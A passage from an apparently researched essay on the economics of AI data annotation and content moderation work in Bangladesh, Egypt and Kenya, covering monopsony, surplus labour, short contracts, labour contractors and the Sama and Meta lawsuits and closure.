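Bangladesh has no PayPal service, so workers there often rely on agents who take a cut. Rahman and Sultana report that most major freelance platforms also deduct 20% of each payment. Some workers try to avoid the fee by hiding their phone numbers in screenshots so clients can pay them directly. These charges make it harder to save, which is part of blocked advance. They are weaker evidence of vendor lock-in, because an unpaid balance of a few dollars gives workers little reason to stay long.

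Closing an account forces a worker off the platform, and it can also keep her from advancing by erasing her rating and sometimes her unpaid earnings. Twelve of the Bangladeshi participants said that automated systems had penalised or banned them without a sufficient explanation. One was working on a chatbot that had to detect inappropriate language. He uploaded a file of test phrases, and the platform's software flagged his account because of their content. This is a hazard for safety work, which often requires handling offensive text. Another participant opened a new account after moving to Japan and lost both the new one and the old one.

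The Aapti Institute also reports that workers can lose their accounts without a clear reason or a chance to appeal. It cites a worker who responded to removals by using relatives' accounts. Someone who goes to that trouble to keep doing small online tasks probably has few better options, which suggests occupational lock-in even though the platform was trying to remove the worker.

### Pay by country, and few posts to rise to

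Companies can set pay by the location of a worker's account, and some penalise workers who hide their location with a virtual private network. One respondent in *Data Work in Egypt* estimated that tasks paying $20 in Egypt paid $450 overseas, though this may be an extreme case. A Bangladeshi freelancer said clients paid $10 for work that would cost $50 elsewhere.

One of the people Rahman and Sultana interviewed had tested this himself. A friend in the United States lent him an identity, a phone number and a bank account, and let him work through a computer there. He said he earned far more with the American profile than he could have with a Bangladeshi one. Because the same person was doing the work, this is about as close to an experiment as the interviews get. It is only one case, and clients may have been paying for other things they associated with an American, such as shared working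 hours. But it suggests that a worker's apparent country can keep her in a low tier however good her work is.

Even without country tiers, labellers may have few better jobs to move up to. Suppose a vendor has one team leader for every ten labellers, and leaders stay for four years and labellers for two. Over four years, the vendor hires 20 labellers to fill the ten places and promotes one of them, so each has a 5% chance of promotion. Promotion may also raise pay only modestly. On Sama's work for ChatGPT, quality analysts took home at most about 50% more than the lowest-paid labellers.

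Platforms often offer workers no path to promotion, although a few people find their own way to advance. Habib, one of three workers whose lives *'Ghostcrafting AI'* describes in detail, learned online data entry by renting a computer in a cybercafé for 10 to 12 hours a day. He now runs a small training centre and has five people working under him. Shamim said that his situation had not improved much after several years, and he has put off marriage until he has more money. Abdullah left a clothing shop that paid about $100 a month, and now supplements his platform income with a part-time job at a fuel station that pays $90.

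The researchers chose these three people to show different paths into the work, so their cases don't show how common each path is. Habib said that most people drop out within the first five or six years. His success shows that workers can advance, but he succeeded partly by teaching newcomers, and an industry can't employ all its workers as trainers.

### Too many workers for the jobs

Even if platforms removed all these barriers, pay might stay low because so many people want the work. The economist W. Arthur Lewis set out the classic version of this argument in 1954. He reasoned that many people in a poor country work on family farms or in petty trade, where losing one worker would hardly reduce output. A modern firm can hire them for slightly more than they earn there, and can hire more people at the same wage as it expands. Wages start to rise only when this surplus of labour runs out.

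Lewis's surplus-labour argument fits annotation quite well, and it can explain low pay without hidden ratings, withheld pay or scheming employers. A vendor can recruit anyone with a suitable education and an internet connection, and an estimated 160 million people worldwide have registered on online labour platforms. Wilson and colleagues cite surplus labour and weak regulation as reasons companies in Kenya can offer low wages and precarious contracts. If Lewis's argument is right about annotators, making ratings portable would help individual workers but leave the general level of pay much the same, and the most useful remedy would be more jobs of any kind.

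In the simplest version of this account, competition should push pay down to the least workers will accept. Stanton and Thomas (2025), in *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms*, tested whether this happened on a large freelance platform, using data on about 170,000 job openings from January 2008 to June 2010. In an average month, about 16,600 people applied for 5,600 jobs, and only 1,100 got one.

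Despite this competition, successful applicants earned an estimated $1.97 an hour more than the least they would have accepted. Buyers gained $2.27 an hour, so workers got about 46% of the total gain. Stanton and Thomas attribute this partly to differences buyers saw between workers. The average buyer also considered only 18 applicants before deciding, which limited direct competition between similar workers. In the model, workers' rates averaged 28% above their costs, and 113 workers surveyed in 2023 reported similar margins of 23% to 38%.

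Annotators probably have less protection than workers on the freelance platform, who named their own price. Clients or vendors usually set the pay for annotation, and people who compare chatbot answers are easier to replace than web designers. The study also measured gains against a worker's next best option, so someone with terrible alternatives could gain a lot and still be poor. The result shows that a crowd of applicants doesn't always drive pay to the minimum, but annotators probably keep less than 46% of the gain.

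### Monopsony and the 9% wage

Monopsony is an employer's power to pay workers less than their output is worth because they can't easily switch employers. Like surplus labour, it can keep pay low. If there is a large surplus of workers, a slightly better offer from one buyer should attract many of them, but if the buyer has monopsony power it attracts very few, because workers don't notice the offer, can't take it up or prefer the tasks they already do.

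Economists measure this response with the elasticity of labour supply, e, which is the percentage rise in the number of workers when a buyer raises pay by 1%. Let p be the marginal product, the value that one more unit of work adds for the buyer, and let w be the wage. If e stays constant, the number of workers is proportional to w^e, and so:

profit ∝ (p − w) × w^e

A higher wage attracts more workers but leaves less profit on each. Profit is highest where the two effects balance, at:

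w = p × e / (1 + e)

If e is 10, workers get 91% of their marginal product, and if e is 1 they get half. In *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (2020), Dube, Jacobs and colleagues estimated e for Mechanical Turk. They used machine learning to compare otherwise similar tasks that paid different amounts, and reanalysed five experiments that had varied pay at random. Both methods gave an elasticity of about 0.1:

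w / p = 0.1 / 1.1 ≈ 9%

To see why such a low elasticity favours the buyer, suppose 100 workers each do a task for $1. Raising the pay to $1.10 brings in one more worker, but the buyer must then pay all 101 the higher rate. The bill rises from $100 to $111.10, so the extra worker costs $11.10. Unless her work is worth at least that much, the buyer is better off keeping the pay at $1.

Buyers have a lot of power even though anyone can leave the website with a click. Suresh Naidu, who worked on the study, gave three reasons in Good Authority's *Online labor markets may look competitive. They aren't* (2018). About 10% of buyers posted 98 to 99% of the tasks. The search tools were crude, so workers couldn't sort tasks by actual hourly pay. Workers also had their own preferences about tasks, which made them less sensitive to pay. Naidu put the elasticity slightly higher, at 0.14, which would give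 workers 12% of their marginal product.

The 9% is what workers would receive if buyers knew the elasticity and used all the power it gave them, not a measurement of what workers did receive. Many buyers don't seem to use that power fully. Of the 52 buyers Rothschild and colleagues interviewed, 11 based pay on their local minimum wage and their own guess at how long the task would take, and another 11 just picked an amount. But most of the 52 were buying work for research, and commercial buyers may bargain harder.

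The elasticity also describes how people respond to one buyer's tasks on one site. A worker who ignores an extra ten cents today might still leave annotation if her pay stayed low for a year, so the long-run elasticity could be much higher. The study also didn't estimate the elasticity for employees of outsourcing companies or for people who give safety feedback. Sama's junior labellers took home about 11% of what OpenAI paid for an hour of their work. That share looks similar, but it isn't directly comparable because OpenAI's price covered much more than their labour.

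A minimum-wage experiment gives reason to doubt that buyers have this much power everywhere. Horton (2025), in *Price Floors and Employer Preferences*, studied an online labour market where firms were randomly assigned minimum hourly wages. The experiment covered 160,000 job postings and used minimums of $0, $2, $3 and $4, according to Marginal Revolution's *RCTs and the minimum wage* (2021). Under a minimum wage, fewer firms hired anyone and total hours fell substantially, although the firms that did hire paid more. If firms had been paying only 9% of what the work was worth, doubling the wage would still have left them a large profit, and few would have had reason to stop hiring.

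The firms that kept hiring turned to more productive workers. Marginal Revolution's *The Minimum Wage in an Online Job Market* (2018) adds that hiring shifted from Bangladeshis to Americans. The strong form of adverse incorporation compares a job with the same job on better terms, but for some Bangladeshi freelancers, the alternative to low pay may have been no job on that platform.

The result is less worrying for workers at outsourcing companies. On a freelance platform, the wage makes up most of the price, so a higher wage raises the buyer's costs almost in proportion. At Sama, take-home pay was a small part of the price, so a modest raise would hardly have changed OpenAI's bill. It would probably not have driven many buyers away unless a rival vendor was offering the same work for less.

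Monopsony could also be part of adverse incorporation, as one way buyers capture value. But it doesn't depend on workers being poor. A hospital that is the only employer of surgeons in its area can underpay them without making them chronically poor.

### Separate markets and closed doors

The theory of segmented labour markets offers another explanation. The economists Peter Doeringer and Michael Piore argued in 1971 that some jobs come with training, security and promotion while others have none of these, and that workers in the bad jobs often can't move into the good ones even when they could do them. AI training seems to be divided in this way, since most of the well-paid jobs listed on AITraining.jobs are not open worldwide. Bianet found that some people in the better-paid tier already have full-time jobs and do the work in their spare time.

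Skill explains part of the pay gap between the tiers. A company has to pay more for a cardiologist to check medical answers than for somebody to mark rude words. Evidence of segmentation would be two people of equal ability getting different rates or different access, as when a Kenyan cardiologist can't apply for a job open to an American one. The freelancer with the borrowed American profile is a better example than the job listings, because his skills didn't change.

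If segmentation is the main reason for low pay, opening the better tier to workers in the South would help those who qualified for it. Segmentation need not make people in the lower tier chronically poor, since low wages can still be enough to live on. If workers are adversely incorporated, the terms of their work also help to keep their households poor.

Workers may stay simply because other employers won't hire them, which is a form of social exclusion. When Pidoux and colleagues surveyed 81 data workers in Africa, 67 (83%) were unemployed. This might mean that people who leave the industry can't find other work. But 78 of the 81 had been content moderators, and former workers may have been more willing to talk than current ones, so the survey doesn't show how often people who leave annotation end up unemployed.

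### What each explanation predicts

All these explanations could be partly true at once. A surplus of workers could make pay low in general, for example, while country tiers decide who gets the exceptions. But on their own they lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | Turnover | Pay after years of experience | Effect of a new buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse incorporation (strong form) | People may change vendors often but seldom leave for better work | Rises too little to let them save or move up | Little improvement unless the buyer offers better terms |
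| Surplus labour | People who leave are easy to replace at the same wage | Rises little, because newcomers can soon do the job | More jobs at about the same pay, until the surplus runs out |
| Monopsony | Few people leave a buyer when its pay falls | Can rise with skill but stays below the value of the work | Pay rises, because workers have somewhere else to go |
| Segmented markets | High in the low tier, with few moves into the high tier | Flat in the low tier and rising in the high tier | Helps mainly the tier in which the buyer hires |
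| Social exclusion | Few people leave, because other employers won't have them | May rise for those who get in | The people it hires gain, even at the existing rate |

The explanations differ most over what happens when new buyers arrive, and none of the studies of annotators tests this. One of the Bangladeshi participants recalled a time when the freelance platform Upwork didn't let people in Bangladesh sign up. When a platform opens to a country, researchers could compare what other buyers there pay before and after. Higher pay would support monopsony, while more work at the old rate would fit surplus labour better.

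Dube and colleagues found that workers on Mechanical Turk responded very little to pay, which supports the monopsony prediction for that platform. Turnover rates alone can't distinguish between most of the other explanations. Egyptian workers changed platforms often, while entry-level staff at Sama stayed much longer on average, but either pattern could occur whether or not workers had good prospects. Where workers went next is more informative. The higher earnings of former Sama employees count against the idea that annotation generally leaves people unable to do other work, but there is no comparable evidence for people who leave platforms.

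The existing evidence is most informative about how pay varies with experience. In the Kenyan survey, Wilson and colleagues found that more experienced workers tended to earn more. This counts against the simplest surplus-labour account and any claim that data workers can't advance at all. But people who were doing badly may have left early, which would make experience look more valuable than it is. The gains also seem limited, since most respondents had at least four years' experience but nearly all of them still earned less than the national average.

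## Whether short contracts defeat the comparison

The best-known examples of adverse incorporation involve people who depend on the same patron or employer for years. Wood's poor household gives up its prospects to keep a patron's protection, and Isak owed money to the farm that paid his wages. An annotator whose project ends on Friday may have neither a patron nor a debt. A critic could therefore argue:

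1. Adverse incorporation requires a lasting tie between a worker and the people who profit from her work.
2. Annotators work on short contracts or single projects, so they have no lasting tie.
3. Annotators are therefore not adversely incorporated.

This argument counts only against the strong form of the concept, in which the work helps to cause lasting poverty. It is fair to ask how a ten-week job could do that. But a vendor or developer can take a disproportionate share of the value even from work that lasts an afternoon.

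### How long the contracts last

The fullest evidence on contract length comes from Africa and mostly concerns content moderators. Pidoux and colleagues, who gathered it, are three researchers connected with PersonalData.IO, a data-rights organisation, and five officers of the African Content Moderators Union, all former vendor workers. From August 2024 to March 2025, they worked first on a map of the industry and then on a questionnaire.

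For the map, the union members listed the companies they knew of, and the group collected public information from those companies' websites. The group needed the members' knowledge because vendors change their names and sometimes describe data work as "call centre services". The group found 17 firms that moderate content or annotate data. Six had headquarters in Africa, five in North America, four in Europe, and one each in the Middle East and South-east Asia. Ten of the 17 were active in Africa at the time, and together they operated in 43 of the continent's 55 countries.

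The map is a better guide to where these firms operate than to how much data work they do there, because some of their offices also run call centres. Its figures for company size are less reliable. It lists one firm, Africashore, as having more than three million employees, which would make it one of the largest employers in the world.

The group based the questionnaire on earlier research and the union members' experience, and the union sent it out through its network. Every question was optional, and 81 people replied. Of the 63 who gave the length of their contract, two-thirds had contracts of a year or less. Fifteen had contracts of less than three months, five of three to six months, and 22 of six to twelve months. Another 14 had contracts of more than a year, and seven had no contract.

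However, many of these contracts were renewed. Of the 55 people who answered a question about renewal, 20 had renewed at least three times, four twice and 14 once, while 13 had never renewed and four didn't know. Sama's workers reported 14 of the 15 shortest contracts and 18 of the 20 cases with three or more renewals, which suggests that Sama kept some people on by giving them one short contract after another. But ten of the 13 people who had never renewed also worked for Sama. In the Nairobi trial, which covered an earlier period, Sama's entry-level staff stayed for 25 months on average, so a job there could last much longer than a contract.

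Only three of the 81 respondents had worked purely as data labellers, although 18 of the moderators had also labelled data. Nearly all of those who gave a location were in Kenya, and 48 of the 68 who named an employer said it was Sama. The union's network may also have reached more people with grievances than a random sample would have. The survey is therefore good evidence about moderators at a few Nairobi vendors, but it provides little evidence about platforms, and Pidoux and colleagues don't present it as representative.

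A contract can also last longer than the paid work it provides. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* (2026) describes a former moderator, Lilian, whose employer repeatedly put her "on the bench". For months at a time she had no stable income and did not know when work would resume. Workers at Sama told CBS News that if they finished a six-month contract in three months, they could lose the pay for the other three. They also said that Sama pushed them to work faster than its clients required, which Sama denied.

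No comparable survey covers people who give safety feedback. Katya's first project for Mercor stopped after two days, but nobody has published how long such projects usually last. The second premise is therefore well supported for some moderators and plausible for many annotators.

### Short jobs and long poverty

The first premise fits badly with the research behind the concept, because many of the workers Phillips describes as adversely incorporated had jobs that lasted only a few months.

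Phillips and Sakamoto (2011), in *The dynamics of adverse incorporation in global production networks*, studied Brazilian cattle ranching. They used government records of 21,313 people inspectors had freed from "slave labour", mostly on farms, between January 2003 and October 2009. The records covered about 68% of those freed in that period. They also traced the ranches' supply chains and interviewed three freed workers, two ranchers, and representatives of a meat company and two supermarkets. They had trouble finding more people to interview because the workers moved often and were reluctant to speak.

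On average, the freed workers had been in their jobs for 3.46 months when inspectors arrived. Some would have stayed longer otherwise, but Phillips and Sakamoto say that the figure matches the usual length of a specific job, such as clearing forest for new pasture on a ranch. A recruiter, known as a *gato* or "cat", typically gave the worker an advance, which became a debt. Employers often held back wages until the job was done. A worker called Adão said, "If you don't finish, they don't pay you." Many ranches were also so remote that it was hard to leave.

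Most of the workers then went home, and many had made the same journey before. Labour inspectors told the researchers that it was not uncommon to find the same person in these conditions more than once. Some workers had a fair idea of what the conditions would be and went anyway, because they had earned enough on earlier trips to make it seem worthwhile. Suppose a man takes one such job every year for ten years. He spends less than three years in these jobs altogether, and less than four months with any one rancher, but he has depended on the same kind of work for a decade.

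In Delhi, Phillips's team surveyed 220 households that did garment work such as embroidery. In 201, families worked in their own homes. The other 19 were small workshops where workers lived with their employer. The team also interviewed garment firms, which passed work to these households through subcontractors, often when orders peaked. Recruiters brought boys from villages to the workshops after paying their parents an advance, and the boys worked off the debt at piece rates.

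The boys' jobs tended to last longer than those on the ranches, so Delhi is weaker evidence about short contracts. But it shows another way a job can do lasting harm. Illiteracy among the working children was nearly double the rate for all the children in the survey. A boy who leaves school to embroider for two years may earn less for the rest of his life, even if he never goes back to the workshop. It is hard to say how much of the damage the work caused, because the households with working children were also much poorer. Their income per person averaged 25% below a poverty line of $2 a day, while the other households averaged about 50% above it.

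Phillips calls arrangements like those on the ranches "neo-bondage", a term from the sociologist Jan Breman. In older forms of bondage, a landlord might control a family for generations, whereas in neo-bondage a debt or unpaid wages hold the worker only until the job is finished. The employer then lets him go, because keeping him through the idle months would cost money. The short contract is therefore part of how the employer profits. The fruit farmers of Ceres also saved money by replacing permanent workers with seasonal ones, although they did not hold the pickers in bondage.

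A critic might reply that Phillips has shown only that the jobs were short, and has assumed that the workers stayed poor. There is some evidence that they did. In the ten towns where the most freed workers had been born, average monthly wages were 47% of the national average, and in some of these towns well over half of residents were poor. But these figures describe whole towns, and nobody followed the workers' own families for several years. The research makes it likely that these men's poverty lasted, but it is less convincing about how much of it the ranch jobs caused.

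Even so, it is enough to defeat the first premise. People can depend for years on work that comes in short pieces, and each employer can profit from their dependence without keeping them for long. The critic could adopt a better premise, that adverse incorporation requires lasting dependence on a kind of work, whoever the employer is. But then short contracts would not be enough to support the objection, because the critic would also have to show that annotators soon leave annotation.

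The many newcomers in the Egyptian survey suggest that some workers do stay only briefly. But most of the Kenyans Wilson and colleagues surveyed had years of experience. AFP (2025) interviewed Kanyugi, a Kenyan who had been labelling images since 2018. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) describes another Kenyan, Edwin Mwaura, who had spent eight years in data labelling, mainly for outsourcing companies. These careers don't show that either man is poor, but they do show that people can stay for years in an industry of short contracts.

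### Workers who can't leave and workers who can't stay

Debt, withheld wages, isolation and sometimes violence kept the workers on the ranches. There is no evidence that vendors commonly control annotators in these ways, so it would be a mistake to conclude that annotators are in neo-bondage too. The research is also about an extreme case, since Brazilian inspectors freed 37,205 people between 1995 and mid-2010 in a country with about 17 million rural workers.

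In AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), Joan Kinyua, who organises data labellers in Kenya, describes workers who work for a full month, don't get paid and have nobody to report it to. This is a serious abuse, but it resembles the ranchers' method only if the worker stays because she hopes to recover the money. If she gives up and finds another vendor, she has lost a month's pay, but the unpaid wages haven't kept her in the job.

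Phillips also argues that the threat of destitution can make workers unfree, even when nobody physically stops them from leaving. By that standard, an annotator who needs next week's wages to pay her rent is partly unfree, but so are many cleaners, drivers and shop assistants. If the comparison with the ranches depends only on workers needing the money, it does little to distinguish annotation from other low-paid work.

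Phillips's ranch workers couldn't leave before the job ended, and one who stopped early could lose his wages. Many annotators have the opposite problem of being unable to stay after the job ends. Sama's workers told CBS News that they could lose pay by finishing early.

Wood's bargain doesn't fit project workers on platforms well either, because the platform doesn't give them a patron's help in return. When an annotator's project ends, the platform doesn't lend her money, feed her family or promise her another project. Her position is closer to the Hobson's choice that Mosse described. Jobs at outsourcing companies can offer more security, as the Nairobi trial showed.

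Cancelling a ranch worker's debt and paying him on time would let him leave the job. An annotator can usually leave already, so she would gain more from guaranteed hours, notice before a project ends, or some pay between projects.

Short contracts also change what the theory has to explain. Phillips emphasises workers' "disposability". An employer can use the threat of dismissal to discipline workers while they have work, and regular dismissals then leave them insecure. If short contracts keep annotators poor, this is the more likely mechanism, and most of the harm would come from the weeks without pay.

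### What the gaps cost

Suppose a woman earns $2 an hour on annotation projects. She has a project for 26 weeks of the year and works 40 paid hours in each of those weeks. She also spends eight unpaid hours every week of the year looking for projects and taking qualifying tests.

annual income: 26 × 40 × $2 = $2,080

hours worked: (26 × 40) + (52 × 8) = 1,456

effective pay: $2,080 / 1,456 = $1.43 an hour

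Two other people earn the same rate as she does. One is a student who lives with her parents and does a single eight-week project in the summer, after 16 hours of searching and tests. The other is a permanent employee who works 40 hours a week all year, with holidays left out to keep the sums simple. The two workers who support themselves each need $60 a week to live on, or $3,120 a year.

| | Repeat project worker | Student with one project | Permanent employee |
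|---|---|---|---|
| Paid hours | 1,040 | 320 | 2,080 |
| Unpaid hours | 416 | 16 | 0 |
| Annual income | $2,080 | $640 | $4,160 |
| Effective hourly pay | $1.43 | $1.90 | $2.00 |
| Left after a year's living costs | −$1,040 | Her parents pay them | $1,040 |

All three women would report the same hourly wage in a survey, but the permanent employee can save while the repeat project worker goes into debt. The student earns the least in total, yet the work does her no obvious harm and may pay for some of her books. The critic is right about her, because one short project is very unlikely to keep anybody poor for years.

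The unpaid hours make the project worker's year more tiring, but they aren't the main reason she is short of money. Halving them would raise her effective pay to $1.67 an hour but leave her income at $2,080. She would still need 13 more paid weeks to cover her living costs.

She could also fill the gaps with other work. Twenty hours a week at $2 an hour during the 26 empty weeks would bring in the missing $1,040. Whether short contracts impoverish her therefore depends on what other work is available, and nearly half of the Egyptian respondents had another job. Unlike a fruit picker, who knows roughly when the harvest will start, an annotator often doesn't know when the next project will come. This uncertainty, which was also a drawback of Lilian's bench, makes it hard to promise an employer three months in a shop.

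A permanent contract wouldn't solve the problem for everyone. If a vendor has enough work to occupy one person all year, it can hire one permanent employee or two project workers for six months each. The wage bill is $4,160 either way. The permanent employee saves $1,040 over the year, but the other woman has no job. If they work six months each, each woman falls $1,040 short of her expenses for the year. Replacing short contracts with permanent ones could therefore lift one woman out of adverse incorporation but exclude the other from the work.

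The vendor could avoid this choice by paying both women something between projects, but someone would have to bear the cost. A vendor with many clients can bear it more easily than a single worker can, because it can move people to a new project when an old one ends. A vendor that depends heavily on one client has fewer projects to move people to, and might have to charge that client more. Short contracts let the vendor and its client leave the cost of the weeks without work to the worker.

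Nobody has measured how many annotators resemble each of these three women. A useful survey would ask about paid weeks in the past year, unpaid hours and income from other work, as well as the hourly rate.

### Who counts as the employer

Short contracts are easier to arrange when the company that needs the work isn't the legal employer. *Labour chains* (Barrientos 2011) examines labour contractors, who supply workers to farms and factories. Its evidence includes research on fruit and vegetable growers in South Africa and Britain, and studies of other industries, such as garments in Delhi.

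In ordinary employment, the firm that uses a person's labour also owes her the minimum wage, notice and whatever else the law requires. Lawyers call the arrangement with a contractor a triangular employment relationship. The worker picks fruit for the farm, the farm pays the contractor, and the contractor pays the worker and is usually her legal employer. The supermarket that buys the fruit owes the pickers nothing as an employer, but it can set the price and the delivery date, which largely determine how many pickers the farm needs and what it can pay.

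Barrientos argues that contractors spread because they can supply workers at short notice. If a supermarket suddenly orders more lettuce, the grower needs more people the next morning, and a contractor knows where to find them. A contractor who doesn't have enough workers calls a second contractor, who may call a third, which Barrientos calls a cascade. The grower may never learn who recruited some of the workers, or may choose not to find out.

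The managers of eight garment factories in Delhi all told researchers that they didn't use contract labour, but the researchers found contract workers in seven of the factories. Contractors there paid workers 15 to 30% less than the wage the factory offered and kept the difference. When a 2004 audit in Britain uncovered abuses of South African farm workers, their contractor said that he wasn't liable because he had passed the work to another contractor.

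British figures also suggest a link between powerful buyers and contract labour. In a 2004–05 study of 21,603 horticultural businesses, the 31% that sold to supermarkets hired 54% of the temporary workers who came through contractors, but only 26% of those whom growers recruited directly. Supermarkets' suppliers are probably larger than other growers, which may explain part of the difference. These suppliers also accounted for more of the permanent jobs, so selling to a powerful buyer can bring both good jobs and insecure ones.

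Some workers prefer contractors. Barrientos reports that contractors can keep people in work for more of the year by moving them from farm to farm, and that some provide food or medicine when a worker is ill. Such contractors are much like Wood's patron. An annotation vendor with many clients could offer similar continuity, and the better outsourcing companies sometimes do.

AI developers use vendors in much the same way, including for safety work. Chalkidis quotes Anthropic's statement that the platforms it uses are "responsible for engaging and managing data workers". The workers' tasks included choosing between a model's answers and testing the model for safety vulnerabilities. Barrientos writes mainly about informal contractors, while data vendors are usually registered companies that sell a finished service, but the legal effect is similar. A developer can end many people's jobs by moving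 its contract to another vendor, without dismissing anyone itself.

This arrangement can also make a long relationship look like several short ones. Suppose a woman ranks answers for the same developer on five projects over three years, through three vendors. On paper she has had five brief jobs with three companies, but the developer has used her work throughout. In a case like hers, the second premise is mistaken because it equates the length of each contract with the length of the relationship.

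According to Barrientos, abuse in labour contracting has two sources. The buyer may pay the contractor too little to cover legal wages and benefits, or the contractor may use coercion to take more from the workers. There is little evidence of such coercion in annotation. Underpayment by buyers is plausible where vendors compete fiercely on price, although the gap between what OpenAI paid Sama and what the labellers earned suggests that a low price isn't always the cause.

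One remedy is joint liability, which makes the firm that uses the labour answerable when a contractor breaks the law. South Africa wrote this into its employment law for labour brokers. After 21 Chinese cockle pickers drowned in Morecambe Bay in 2004, Britain began to license labour contractors in agriculture and made growers liable for using unlicensed ones. These laws work best when the firm and the worker are in the same country. A Kenyan annotator with a claim against an American developer would first have to find out whose model she had trained, then persuade a court that it had jurisdiction.

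## What happens when workers protest or buyers leave

Kenya's courts have ruled that they can hear a claim by former Facebook moderators in Nairobi against an American technology company. Sama, the vendor that hired the moderators, is closing. Adverse incorporation explains poverty by the terms on which people take part in a market, so the idea is hard to apply to the many former Sama workers who no longer take part in it.

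### When the job disappears

The anthropologist James Ferguson described a similar loss in *Expectations of Modernity* (1999), his study of mineworkers on Zambia's Copperbelt. In the 1960s, copper mining brought them steady wages and a life in town. When the industry declined from the mid-1970s, many lost both, along with the future they had expected. Ferguson called this abjection, which means being thrown out of an economic role one had been drawn into. Unlike people who never had the role, those who lose it have already arranged their skills, homes and debts around it. Sarah Bracking took up the idea in her work on chronic poverty.

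Adverse incorporation is a concept about inclusion, but it can also cover workers who have been dismissed if the terms of their old job help explain why losing it does so much damage. Suppose a labelling centre dismisses two women. One has six months' savings and a reference that describes her work. The other could never save, has signed an agreement not to discuss what she did, and needs the job to keep her work permit. The second woman is poorer after the dismissal partly because of how the centre employed her. Adverse incorporation explains very little about the first woman's situation, and if she can't find another job, the reason is a shortage of jobs.

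When Sama closed its moderation hub in 2023, several employees were left without work permits, Criddle and Murgia reported in the *Financial Times* (*Meta closes east African content moderation hub run by Sama*, 2023). These employees had come to Nairobi from other African countries because the work required speakers of their languages.

### Whether moderators can sue Meta

Meta first hired Sama in 2017 to label data, and within two years the Nairobi office was also moderating content. In 2019 Daniel Motaung, a South African moderator, led an attempt to form a union there, and Sama dismissed him. *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* (Vota, 2026) reports that Sama wrote in his dismissal letter that he had put its relationship with Facebook at great risk. Sama says it fired him for bullying and coercing colleagues.

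Motaung sued Meta and Sama in May 2022. Nothias's (2026) chronology of the Kenyan cases lists human trafficking, irregular pay, poor mental health support and union-busting among Motaung's allegations. In January 2023 Sama announced that it would stop moderating content and cut about 200 jobs. Two months later a group of moderators, eventually more than 180, brought a second suit. They called the job cuts a sham meant to punish them for Motaung's case, and alleged that Meta had told its new vendor, Majorel, not to hire them.

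Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over a foreign company with no operations in the country, and that Sama employed the moderators. The courts have settled only the first argument. Labour court judges ruled against Meta in early 2023, partly because it offers its products to Kenyans and earns advertising revenue there. Associated Press' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court* reports that the Court of Appeal agreed in September 2024 that the moderators could sue Meta in Kenya.

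The moderators won the second argument at first. In June 2023 a labour court judge found that Meta was their principal employer and issued many interim orders. Meta and Sama had to keep the moderators' contracts in force until the trial and provide proper psychiatric care. The judge also barred Meta from giving the region's moderation work to Majorel's staff unless it kept the existing moderators on.

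On the same day as its ruling on jurisdiction, the Court of Appeal set all of this aside. In its judgment, *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others* (Kenya Law, 2024), the court criticised the judge for deciding disputed facts before anyone had tested the evidence at trial. It left open whether Meta was an employer. The 2023 finding no longer has legal force, though Nothias's chronology includes it without mentioning that it was set aside.

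The interim orders also show how protecting one group of workers can hurt another. Majorel had already recruited people for the moderation work and begun training them. It warned that the orders would make its staff redundant, and its lawyer later told the appeal judges that the orders had stopped it from moderating and put it under severe financial pressure.

Since then the case has moved slowly. The labour court refused to pause it while Meta sought an appeal to the Supreme Court, according to Nation.Africa's *Kenyan judge declines to suspend case against Facebook*. The court then postponed rulings planned for 12 February 2026. One claimant, Kiana Monique Arendse, said the long case had affected her ability to find work and support her family, according to allAfrica's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry From Petitioners* (2026). In April the court ordered a Meta director and several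 of Sama's witnesses to face cross-examination, Capital FM's *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026) reports. The court also refused Sama's request to dismiss Motaung's amended claim, but the parties were still waiting for a hearing date.

Almost four years after Motaung sued, no court had decided whether his allegations were true. A worker with no savings would find it hard to wait that long, even if her lawyers charged nothing.

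### The end of Sama

On 16 April 2026, six days before that ruling, Sama gave notice that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi after Meta ended a contract that supported a significant part of the office's work. Sama said it had tried to keep the contract, and its country head, Annepeace Alwala, called such changes standard in the industry (Capital FM, *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit*, 2026). Sama had left moderation by then but still labelled AI data for Meta (Associated Press, 2026), so most of those who lost their jobs were probably annotators. It is not known how many of them gave safety feedback.

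Meta's reason for leaving is also unknown. Kenya's data protection office had recently confirmed an investigation involving Ray-Ban smart glasses, and HapaKenya (2026) reports speculation that Meta was retreating from it. WeeTracker's *How Losing One Client Suddenly Collapsed 1000+ Jobs In Kenya’s AI Hub* (2026) points instead to automation and cheaper suppliers but gives no source.

Sama said at the time that it would continue data annotation and model evaluation, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*. Less than seven months later, Perrigo's (2026) *Time* article, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, reported that Sama had told its creditors in a letter that it was winding down and liquidating its assets.

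It would be easy to conclude that the moderators' lawsuits destroyed Sama, but that is Sama's explanation. The accounts differ as follows:

| Event | The companies' account | The claimants' account | What is established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancies of 2023 | Sama was leaving moderation and abolished every moderator's post | The companies were retaliating for Motaung's suit | Sama left moderation and cut about 200 jobs. No trial has examined the motive |
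| Who employed the moderators | Sama, under written contracts | Meta too | The trial court has yet to decide |
| Layoffs of April 2026 | Meta ended a major contract | Their suits concern earlier events | Sama gave notice to 1,108 people. Meta's reason is unknown |
| Liquidation of November 2026 | Sama blames lawsuits | The companies' conduct made the lawsuits necessary | Sama is closing. How much the lawsuits contributed is unknown |

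Lawsuits can ruin a company long before a verdict, because lawyers cost money and lenders and clients may stay away. Losing Meta must also have hurt Sama badly. The lawsuits may have caused that loss too, but if Meta left for cheaper suppliers, Sama might have failed without being sued.

Sources disagree about how much the moderators are seeking. The Associated Press reports $1.6 billion, but Nothias says that sum was sought in a separate suit over hate speech in Ethiopia. Nation.Africa reports 25.9 billion shillings, roughly $200 million.

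The liquidation also makes the question of who employed the moderators more urgent, because if they win against Sama alone, they will have to join its other creditors and may recover little. Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*, reports that The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, is calling for compensation, investigations and tighter rules for outsourcing. The organisation argues that the present system leaves workers pursuing claims against a contractor instead of the company that benefited from their work.

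### What a mass layoff does to a good job

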